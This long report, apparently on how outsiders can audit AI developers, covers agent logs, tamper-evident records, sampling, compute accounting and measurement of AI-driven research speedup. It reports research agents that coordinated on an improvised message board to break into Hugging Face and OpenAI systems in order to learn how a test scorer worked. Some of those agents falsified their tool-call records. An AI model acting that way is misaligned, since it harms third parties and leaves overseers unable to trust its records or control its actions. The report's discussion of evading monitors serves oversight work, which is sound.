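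OpenAI had also given many research agents the same credential for that store. When agents share a credential, a log entry shows that one of them acted but not which one. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research work in early July.

### What the records revealed about the Hugging Face attack

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) makes the fullest outside use of such records so far. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning, and a copy of the agents' improvised message board. By matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them, the investigators worked out that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that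 OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

The agents' written reasoning also gave evidence of motive. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Network logs alone would have shown the break-in but not the reason for it.

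Hugging Face's records confirmed the link. Its log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. The company's records helped to establish the extent of the damage too. The agents read five customer datasets and no other customer content, according to the account quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

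Wijk and colleagues do not know why a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They could not run experiments on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI also limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, although agents had been using improvised message boards since May and attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The agreed scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

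OpenAI's records of its staff's decisions are just as important for an audit. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. A second alert on 5 July led OpenAI to find an administrator-level break-in on the software store and take the store offline. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and four days later agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. An auditor who reviewed the decision that closed each serious alert could have questioned the 27 June decision two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

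### Are the records complete?

An audit should begin by checking for missing records, because the rest of the audit depends on the records being complete. OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. That method favours agents whose part in the attack the company already understands. After the investigators pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had interacted with the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were in the first set.

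The investigators then picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but because many transcripts had gaps, the recorded actions covered only a little over 90%. The test was possible because the board and the transcripts both recorded the same events. The sample was small, so even if the investigators had traced all 100 messages, up to about 3% of all messages on the board could still have come from actions missing from the transcripts, at 95% confidence.

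Auditors can use the same method routinely. They might sample 200 jobs from the computing cluster's scheduler and look for each one in the agents' logs. If six were missing, they would estimate that the logs omit 3% of jobs, with a plausible range of about 1% to 6%. They would then look for what the six had in common. The method cannot reveal a job that is missing from both records, which is one reason to examine the chips themselves.

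*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues that any claim that no agent broke a rule should be backed by independent records that would have shown a violation. It cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into agents' records. Checks on a log kept by the software running the agent caught none of them, while checks on a log kept outside that software caught all 28. The researchers chose the faults themselves, so an outside log would probably do less well in practice. The result is still a good reason for a separate team, or preferably the auditor, to keep a second log.

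Auditors also have to ask which activities the company monitors. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that over five months an AI monitor at OpenAI checked tens of millions of internal coding sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them during deliberate tests, and no real session triggered the highest alert level. But OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on coding rather than research workloads, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of a research workload. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* recommends, as a reasonable minimum, that companies log all internal use of their most advanced models, analyse the logs and follow up on worrying patterns.

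### Protecting the records from alteration

The next step is to make sure nobody can change the records without being noticed. The usual method uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing a single comma in the data gives a completely different hash. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it.

For example, if someone edited entry 500 in a log of 10,000 entries, its hash would no longer match the copy in entry 501. To hide the edit, they would have to recalculate every later entry, which is easy for anyone who controls the whole log. The company can guard against this by sending the auditor the latest hash every hour, which does not reveal what is in the log. A rewritten log would not match the auditor's hashes. The auditor would miss only changes to entries added since the last hash, if they were made before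 the next one was sent.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system of this kind that also addresses privacy by erasing a record's encrypted contents at a set age while keeping the entry and its hash. The chain still works, and an auditor can still see that an agent made a request and whether the system allowed it. However, if the company erased contents after 90 days, an annual audit could not examine most of the year's sessions in full. For auditors to check a limit on self-improvement, the company therefore needs to keep the contents for at least as long as the interval between audits.

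The hourly hash has to go to someone outside the company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders must still trust a company that runs its own append-only log, which allows new entries but no edits. Agents may also tamper with logs. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the American standards agency NIST, has called for logs that agent systems cannot alter, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026).

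A chain of hashes proves that nobody has changed the entries since they were logged, but not that the entries were true or that the log contains every event. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents another such system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. If an agent never sends events to the recorder, the chain will still be intact but will contain nothing about that agent.

In the Hugging Face investigation, agents had falsified some records of their tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler falsifications. Hashing would have preserved the false entries along with the true ones. OpenAI's report states that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two findings may concern different logs or different runs, and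 an auditor would need to find out which.

### How many sessions to read

Even with complete and secure records, auditors have to choose which sessions to read. If a share *f* of sessions break the limit, the chance that *n* random sessions include at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which follows from the earlier formula for a clean sample. For a 95% chance of including a breach, an auditor needs to sample about 3,000 sessions if *f* is 0.1%, but about three million if *f* is one in a million.

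Reviewers also miss some breaches. If a reviewer recognises a fraction *d* of the breaches they see, the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − (1 − *fd*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *d* = 70%, the sample of 3,000 gives an 88% chance. The next table shows how many sessions an auditor would need to review for a 95% chance of finding a breach.

| Share of sessions that break the limit | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer who recognises 70% | Reading time for the second reviewer, at ten minutes a session |
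|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 430 | 72 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,300 | 720 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 43,000 | 7,200 hours |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 3 million | 4.3 million | 720,000 hours |

The last row would take one person about 400 years of full-time work. The table also assumes that the reviewer has the same chance of recognising every breach. If the reviewer doesn't understand a certain kind of change to training code, reading more sessions will not help.

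Serious cases can be rare. If OpenAI's monitor checked 20 million coding sessions, the 1,000 moderate alerts amount to one for every 20,000 sessions. A random sample of 3,000 sessions would have only about a 14% chance of including at least one of them.

Breaches also tend to cluster. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. If there were 40,000, the 1,200 that used the message board made up 3%, and an auditor who read the transcripts of 100 agents chosen at random from the evaluation would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one that used the board, while an auditor who sampled only coding sessions would have had no chance. It makes sense for auditors to divide the sessions by project and week and sample each group.

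When breaches are very rare, auditors have to look where they are most likely. For example, if a company has a million sessions, ten might break the limit. Agents might have accessed the permission settings in only 2,000 sessions, including nine of those ten. An auditor who reads 1,000 sessions chosen at random from the full million then has about a 1% chance of finding a breach. Choosing the 1,000 at random from those 2,000 instead raises the chance to more than 99%.

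Other good targets are sessions in which an agent could change training code or model weights, had requests refused, or left a gap in its log. But targeted samples cannot show how common breaches are across the company, and they miss kinds of breach that nobody thought to look for. An auditor with time to review 1,000 sessions might therefore choose 800 by risk and the other 200 at random.

### Following a change into the trained model

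To check whether people controlled what went into a new model, an auditor can pick a change, such as a new rule for filtering training data, and trace it from the finished model back to its origin. Reading single sessions will not show this. The launch record identifies the code and data used in the training run, and the version history shows who wrote and approved the change. If an agent wrote it, the auditor should be able to trace the agent's transcript to an assignment written by a person.

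The auditor can test each link by checking that the code the approver saw has the same hash as the code the cluster ran, and that the approval came before the launch. Checking the order requires a precise time for every action. The transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation had only approximate start and end times, and OpenAI said it did not have enough time to reconstruct when individual actions happened. Wijk and colleagues had to estimate these times, and they checked their method against the exact times of 20 tool calls.

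The auditor should also trace work forwards, by picking an idea from a research meeting or an experiment from an agent's log and following it to see where it ended up. The auditor may find that an experiment's later records have disappeared, which is a different problem from the unapproved changes that working backwards can expose.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that companies keep meeting notes, code changes and records of computing jobs for inspectors, or keep a cryptographically signed ledger of their code. The paper is about how governments could enforce an international ban on some AI research, but an auditor checking a voluntary limit would need much the same documents. Scher also suggests comparing the records with a company's products. If the company released a model with a striking new ability that no recorded work could explain, the auditor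 would have reason to suspect that records were missing.

Models can also influence one another through training data. A company might never release an experimental model but still train its next product on that model's answers, so a full trace would include every model that generated or graded training data for the finished model. Wijk and colleagues could not examine whether OpenAI's research model would have contributed to products in this way, because the question was outside their scope.

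### Comparing approvals with the time people spent

An auditor can compare the number of approvals with the time available for them to find out whether the reviewer exercised any judgement, since a signature shows only that someone approved the change. If an engineer approved 240 changes in a week and had the review tool open for six hours, they had an average of 90 seconds for each change. At 200 lines per change, they would have had to read more than two lines a second to read every line.

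A quick approval may be fine for a corrected spelling mistake, so the auditor should concentrate on changes to training objectives, permissions and monitoring. Very short review times are more informative than long ones, because nobody can assess a complicated change in ten seconds, whereas a review tool may stay open for an hour while the engineer does something else. The auditor can also count rejections, since an approver who has accepted 2,000 changes from agents and refused none is probably not looking closely.

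Responses to alerts are easier to time. Since the attack, OpenAI has aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitor detecting worrying activity. It expects the teams that respond to the most serious alerts to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively dismiss an alert within 30 minutes. An auditor could compare the times of the alert, the notification and the pause for every serious alert from the past three months. Any activity that continued for two hours without a conclusive explanation would breach the procedure.

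Scher goes further and suggests putting monitoring software, overseen by inspectors, on employees' work devices. This would measure more accurately how long people spend on reviews, but it would also expose a lot of information about staff that is unrelated to AI. For most audits, the review tool's records, with totals for each approver, would be enough.

### Using AI to review code and logs

Only AI can read millions of sessions. Scher proposes that AI systems screen all code at the riskiest organisations, and possibly their experiment logs and research documents. The AI would report only findings relevant to compliance, so human inspectors would not need to see trade secrets. A developer that refuses to let outsiders read its training code might agree to this. But Scher notes that inspectors would need to verify that the right review takes place every time, and that the reviewing AI is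 competent, resists manipulation and does not sabotage the work.

When Hugging Face responded to the attack, its AI agents analysed the log of more than 17,000 events in hours, which it said would usually take days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. An auditor could do the same with a model that it controls and runs on the developer's premises.

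The job at OpenAI was much larger. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI, and their AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewing agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and one failed to make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive.

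The wording of instructions to a reviewing model can change the result considerably. Using a strict definition, the investigators found that at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates with looser criteria were about 50%. An audit report should therefore publish the criteria along with the figure.

Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as their reviewing model, although it had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. OpenAI also supplied the model, so the review relied partly on a product of the developer being reviewed. An auditor could reduce both problems by running a second model from another company and having people read the sessions where the two models' results differ. This would not catch mistakes that both models make.

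Human spot checks are not a very good way to measure how many breaches a reviewing model misses. Suppose a million sessions include 100 breaches, and the model catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1,000 harmless sessions. People could read all 1,090 flagged sessions in about 180 hours. The ten missed breaches would be among the almost 999,000 sessions the model cleared, and people would have to read about 260,000 of those for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

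A more practical check is to plant known breaches in the records and count how many the model finds. If it found 180 out of 200, its detection rate for breaches of that kind would be about 90%. The auditor should write the planted cases and keep them from the developer, which could otherwise tune the model to find them. OpenAI says its own monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. That is encouraging, but the comparison leaves out any breach that both the employees and the monitor missed.

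## Checking the use of computing power

A job missing from both the scheduler's records and the agents' logs still had to run on a chip. An auditor can ask the developer's suppliers about its chips directly. Manufacturers record how many they sold, cloud providers how many they rented out, and electricity suppliers how much power a site drew.

### Why chips are easier to check than other resources

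*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares the resources that AI development needs by how specialised they are and how much space they take up. Data and algorithms take up very little space, while electricity and water have many other uses. Advanced AI chips are used for little besides large-scale computing, and thousands of them fill a data centre. They are also expensive, at about $30,000 for an Nvidia H100, so companies keep track of them.

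AI developers cannot easily do without chips. Computing makes up a large part of the leading laboratories' costs, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and more of it lets researchers test more ideas. A record of how a company used its chips therefore covers research as well as the training of finished models.

### A compute audit, step by step

The auditor starts by counting the chips. Suppose a developer declares 200,000 chips, each as powerful as an H100. The auditor visits the data centres, checks a random sample of serial numbers and compares the total with suppliers' invoices and cloud contracts. If these list 210,000 chips, the company has to explain where the other 10,000 are. They would have cost about $300 million, so the company should be able to account for them.

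Electricity use gives a second estimate of how many chips a site is running. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts at full load, including its share of servers and cooling, 200,000 chips draw at most 280 megawatts. A site that steadily draws 350 megawatts could be running 50,000 extra chips, or it could have inefficient cooling. Meters on the server racks would help show which, because they exclude the power used for cooling.

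Next, the auditor asks what the company used the chips for. Over 30 days, 200,000 chips provide 144 million chip-hours, which the company might account for like this:

| Declared use | Chip-hours (millions) | What the auditor can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Training main models | 60 | Training records and the number of operations the training needed |
| Research experiments | 30 | A random sample of jobs and the code they ran |
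| Internal AI agents | 6 | The agents' accounts and the amount of text they generated |
| Customers | 40 | Customers' bills |
| Idle time and repairs | 5 | Power readings and maintenance records |
| Unexplained | 3 | |

Customer use is fairly easy to check because financial auditors already examine customers' bills. If a company reported 40 million chip-hours of customer use, but customers paid for only enough output to occupy 30 million, the company would have to explain the other 10 million. Free users might account for them, or the company might have labelled internal work as customer use.

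To check the training figure, the auditor works out how many chip-hours the training should have taken. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that speed, it performs about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> an hour. If the company trained one model with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the training should have taken about 35 million chip-hours, but the company declared 60 million. Either the chips averaged only 23% of peak speed, perhaps because the run kept crashing, or they were also doing something else.

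In practice, chips run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of their peak speed, depending on the work and the software. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers assume the chips ran efficiently, so that a company cannot hide work by pretending to be inefficient. They propose technical help for honest companies that might then fail the check because their software is badly tuned.

They also describe two checks based on the chips' power use. The verifier can use it to estimate the number of operations, or compare its detailed pattern with the pattern that the declared work should produce. The first method is imprecise, partly because training software often repeats a calculation instead of storing the result. The repeated operations use electricity but do not count towards the model's training total.

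A company could also hide work by inflating its declaration. It might claim to have run the same experiment more times than it did, or submit code padded with operations that its chips never performed. Auditors can look for duplicates and re-run part of the work, but Baker and colleagues expect padded code to be harder to catch.

### Shavit's method for checking a training run

Even if the chip-hours add up, the company may have trained a different model from the one it declared. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check this that later work has built on. It was meant for governments enforcing rules on large training runs, and it works as follows:

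1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights saved along the way.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, and the developer matches each chip's snapshots to a training record.
4. The two sides repeat parts of the training under secure conditions, to check that the recorded data and settings really lead to those weights.
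5. Countries that produce chips track where they go, so that nobody can secretly build up a large stock.

The developer can supply hashes of the snapshots and records, so inspectors do not have to see the model or its data. If the developer had trained an undeclared model, snapshots from the chips used to train it would not match any valid record. Inspectors could also use the records to detect whether a developer had split one large run into smaller ones to avoid an approval rule, because each part would start with the weights that the previous part produced.

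Random inspection works well for large runs. If an undeclared run used 1,000 of the 200,000 chips, inspectors who examined 600 chips at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 1,000. If the run used only eight chips, they would have to examine about 62,500 for the same chance. Both figures assume that every chip in the run saved a snapshot.

A developer might invent a training record for a model it trained another way. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents two defences. The developer commits in advance to the starting point for the random choices made in training, so it cannot pick a convenient one afterwards. The verifier also checks whether each saved copy of the model fits its most recent training data unusually well, as models do for a short time after seeing new data. In experiments, these checks caught all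 the known attacks on an earlier method of proving that training took place.

Baker and colleagues caution that researchers have done only limited testing of these defences. The defence that relies on randomly ordered data also does not work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, which is common in reinforcement learning.

Shavit presented the scheme as a design with open problems. Many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features, and the scheme does not cover small training runs.

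### Which methods are ready

Baker and colleagues fit such methods into a broader system meant to confirm four things: that companies describe their declared work accurately, that this work follows the rules, that known chips do no other large-scale work, and that nobody has a large undeclared stock of chips. The system is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat would choose whichever check is easiest to evade. To provide backups, they propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle confirm all four.

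| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of the models, code and data they ran | Early versions exist but are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Separate devices record a sample of the data passing between chips | Needs new analysis methods; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Devices measure power use, and trusted computers re-run samples of declared work | Needs better estimates of normal power use and better defences against faked records |
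| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report breaches through protected channels | Ready, but depends on staff knowing and speaking up |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Possible at short notice, but people may lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence with or without cooperation | Already established in other fields |

Security features built into chips could give the most precise evidence, but they have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers often cannot repair such flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. The features can still help parties that partly trust each other. The UK AI Security Institute used some of them to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic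 and OpenMined, a privacy technology group.

Baker and colleagues designed the layers to work against a government that conspires with its own chip makers, cloud providers and developers. An auditor checking a single company can usually trust more of the evidence. Nvidia has little reason to help a customer falsify the activity counters built into its chips, and a cloud provider that falsified bills would risk its other business. An auditor could therefore start today with invoices, bills, scheduler records and activity counters, without waiting for new sensors.

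This works less well if the cloud provider has a large stake in the developer, as Microsoft has in OpenAI. It works even less well at Google, which designs its own AI chips, runs its own data centres and trains its own models. An auditor there would need more physical checks and more help from Google's suppliers.

### Tests of workload classification in 2026

Companies may refuse to let auditors read their code, so researchers have tried to tell from outside what a chip is doing. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) attached a current probe to one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI computing. Their classifier distinguished training, inference (the use of a trained model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. Training stood out mainly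 because of the optimiser update, the step in which the software adjusts the model's weights.

This is a good result for one chip, but in a large cluster even a small error rate produces many false alarms. If a classifier wrongly labelled 3% of 100,000 inference chips as training, it would raise 3,000 false alarms, and a real training run on eight chips would be very hard to pick out among them. Repeated readings would remove random errors, but they would not help if a particular model always looked as though it were training.

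A company could also alter its software to fool the classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings while trying to disguise training as inference in four ways. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) also tests a classifier that uses operating data from the hardware against operators who try to deceive it. It notes that many proposals for regulating AI computing implicitly assume that someone can reliably identify training.

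*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) includes two kinds of detector. One learns from labelled examples of training, while the other is built without examples of training, attempts at evasion or non-AI work. The second could suit an audit well, because the auditor mainly needs to know whether a chip is doing something other than its declared work. The paper uses five-second readings and counts a reading as training only if it contains a complete optimiser step. A single step can take longer than five seconds in the largest training runs, so results from one chip may not carry over to them.

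The difference between training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may become harder to tell apart, and that developers increasingly improve performance by spending more computation on inference. Models also write training data for other models, and a classifier would label that work as inference even though it is part of model development.

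### Why self-improvement is harder to find

A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. But AI systems that do AI research spend much of their time writing code, which is inference, and running small experiments that look like those of other chip users. A chip's power use would hardly show whether an agent was repairing a customer's website or rewriting the company's training software. The auditor has to find out which account the agent was working for, and that information comes from the company. Scher similarly concludes that a ban on some kinds of AI research would be hard to enforce by classifying chip activity, under most realistic definitions of the banned work.

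In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing power research on algorithms needs. He listed 36 innovations in pre-training, the first main stage of training, used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he estimated the total computation used in the original paper's experiments and the capacity of the chips that ran them. About half of the innovations would have been possible under a limit of eight H100 chips. The same is true of a limit equal to the computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Scher puts these limits at roughly eight H100-equivalents or 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP.

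Eight chips make up 0.004% of a 200,000-chip cluster. At 40% of peak speed, they would perform 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in about three and a half days. They could repeat all the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, in about three and a half hours. The 3 million unexplained chip-hours in the example audit were 2% of the total, enough for more than 4,000 projects of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. A physical check with a margin of error of even 1% would miss any one of these projects. Baker and colleagues limit their system to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, partly because monitoring smaller projects would require checks on consumer hardware.

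These figures probably understate how much computation a developer uses to develop new ideas. Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported, so he left out failed attempts, and he often had no data on later tests at larger scale. He also excluded closed models and innovations in the later stages of training. Excluding innovations that needed almost no computation, the amount used per innovation was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which would keep those chips busy for about a month. But researchers with less computing power would find ways to use less, so they may have used more in the past than they needed.

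Auditors have a better chance of detecting larger experiments. Scher cites two senior Google researchers, Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, who say that many ideas work in small experiments but fail at larger scale. He also cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the benefits of several of the most important innovations depend on scale. Developers therefore have to retest promising ideas with much more computing power.

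For example, AI agents might test 1,000 ideas with 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP each, and the company might then test the best ten with 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP each. Both stages would use the same total computation. The small jobs would be easy to overlook, but each large one would occupy 1,000 chips for about three days. An auditor could review every job above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and ask where the idea came from.

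Scher also suggests that auditors check the code of large training runs for new methods. A method discovered in hidden experiments would appear in this code once the company used it to train a large model, and the auditor could then ask to see those experiments. This check would miss discoveries used only on a small scale. There is also no conclusive public evidence on how much a shortage of computing power holds back AI research.

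### Which claims a compute audit can support

Claims about the total computation used for training are the easiest to support. In the example, 3 million unexplained chip-hours at 40% of peak speed would be enough for an undeclared training run of about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the size at which California's law begins to apply, would need about 70 million chip-hours, or nearly half the month's supply. The auditor could therefore conclude with some confidence that the company had not done an undeclared run of that size on the declared chips that month. The same audit could not rule out an undeclared run above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

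An audit can also support a claim about how a company divides its computing power between research and customers. Customers used 40 million of the 136 million chip-hours that the company declared for actual work, or about 29%. If that fell to 15% over the following year, the company would be putting a larger share of its capacity into developing AI, whatever it said in public.

A claim about the chip-hours used by research agents needs to specify whether it includes the experiments those agents launch. The example company declared 6 million chip-hours for internal agents, but that covers only running the agents. If the agents also launched experiments that used 20 million chip-hours, their total would be 26 million. An auditor could calculate the total if every job were labeled with the agent or person that launched it, and could check a sample of the labels against the agents' logs.

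Chip-hours do not show whether a person or an agent decided to run an experiment. An experiment that a researcher spent a week planning uses the same computing power as an identical one that an agent chose and launched overnight. If a company promises that people will decide which ideas to pursue, an auditor has to look at how those decisions were made, even if every chip-hour is accounted for.

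## Measuring how far AI speeds up a developer's research

Even a full account of the chip-hours a developer used might not reveal that it was improving its models twice as fast as the year before. METR made the fullest outside attempt so far to measure such a speedup, at Anthropic between August and October 2026.

In its assessment, published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the increase came from using AI in research. METR did not find that AI was improving itself without humans. Anthropic told METR that AI mainly assisted its researchers, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

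### What Anthropic showed METR

The assessment ran for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the data it received, which included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amounts that agents spent on them;
- past figures for the efficiency of algorithms, data and computing in both main stages of training;
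- the computing power used for training;
- staff numbers, and records that credited progress to particular people;
- code output and spending on AI agents over time;
- staff surveys, and internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously;
- Anthropic's own analyses, and its forecasts for a future model.

METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. METR and Anthropic agreed on the scope of the interviews beforehand and left out the most sensitive subjects. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive to share.

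Two Anthropic researchers worked closely with METR throughout, collecting data, doing some of the analysis and commenting on METR's work. METR believes that nobody at the company knows more about measuring the acceleration than they do. Their help probably saved METR weeks, but it also meant that much of the evidence came through the people whose estimates METR was checking. METR's team with employee-level access, which works under a separate agreement, would be better placed to look for records that nobody had offered.

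### From benchmark scores to a rate of progress

METR's main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Single benchmarks stop measuring progress once models approach a perfect score, and an index avoids this problem.

Epoch AI's index puts models and benchmarks on the same scale. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, which reflects how sharply scores rise as models improve. The expected score is then

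1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *a*(*C* − *D*) is 2, it should score about 88%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Harder benchmarks can join the index later, because scores from models tested on both old and new benchmarks put them on the same scale.

METR estimated the acceleration by comparing how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. It rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the result varied even more widely with the choice of method. The comparison also assumes that one point on the index represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as at the bottom, which nobody can check directly.

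METR's overall judgement is that it would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3, a wider range than the interval. That judgement covers only "well-specified tasks", such as fixing a program until it passes a set of tests. METR is less sure how the speed-up carries over to broader, vaguer work.

Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure is considerably higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July and Model 4 in September or October.

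Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could explain the data as a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. The newer models make that explanation hard to defend. They also strongly influence the result, because points at the end of a trend line affect its slope more than points in the middle.

An auditor using such models should date them consistently. Suppose an index rises 24 points between two models that a company finished training 15 months apart, a rate of 1.6 points a month. If the auditor dates the first model by its release, three months after training ended, and the second by the end of its training, the gap appears to be 12 months and the rate 2 points a month, which is 25% too high.

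The reference period matters as much as the recent data. METR's conclusion compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR also reported that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

These periods may not have been typical. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its public index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. METR's main reference period falls almost entirely after that acceleration, which makes it a fairly demanding comparison. If Anthropic's models had followed the same pattern as the public index, they would now be improving about 3.6 times as fast as before April 2024. But METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow,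 which would make the recent rate look more impressive than it is.

### What a factor of 1.9 means

The table converts METR's figures into months of progress at the old rate. The conversions are simple arithmetic and do not come from METR.

| Acceleration factor | Where the factor comes from | Progress in 12 months, in months at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Low end of METR's overall judgement | 16 |
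| 1.5 | Lower end of the 95% interval | 18 |
| 1.9 | Central estimate from the index | 23 |
| 2.0 | Anthropic's threshold | 24 |
| 2.8 | Upper end of the 95% interval | 34 |
| 3.0 | High end of METR's overall judgement | 36 |

The central estimate is only about one month of progress from the threshold, while the interval spans 16 months. Roughly, if the interval is read as a range of probabilities, there is about a 40% chance that the true factor exceeds 2. That calculation ignores any uncertainty about the index or the reference period.

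A factor of 1.9 does not mean that Anthropic releases models 1.9 times as often, or that Claude's usefulness to customers has grown 1.9 times as fast as before. METR says its estimate could be too high or too low. The index favours tasks with easily verified answers, so it may exaggerate overall progress. But growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and some of the rates METR examined had risen further in recent months.

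### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic could still have used far more training compute in 2026 than in 2025, because steady growth would not make progress speed up. If training compute grew fourfold every year, for example, it would add about the same amount to progress each year.

That finding still leaves other explanations, such as more computing power for experiments, new staff, better data or one very good idea. The acceleration in Epoch AI's index in April 2024 was about as large as Anthropic's, and it coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. A near-doubling in the rate of progress therefore doesn't by itself show that AI has taken over much of the research.

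Anthropic interviewed the researchers behind Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026, and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research without significant help from AI. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's statement, in which the company called the interviews its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was least able to substantiate publicly.

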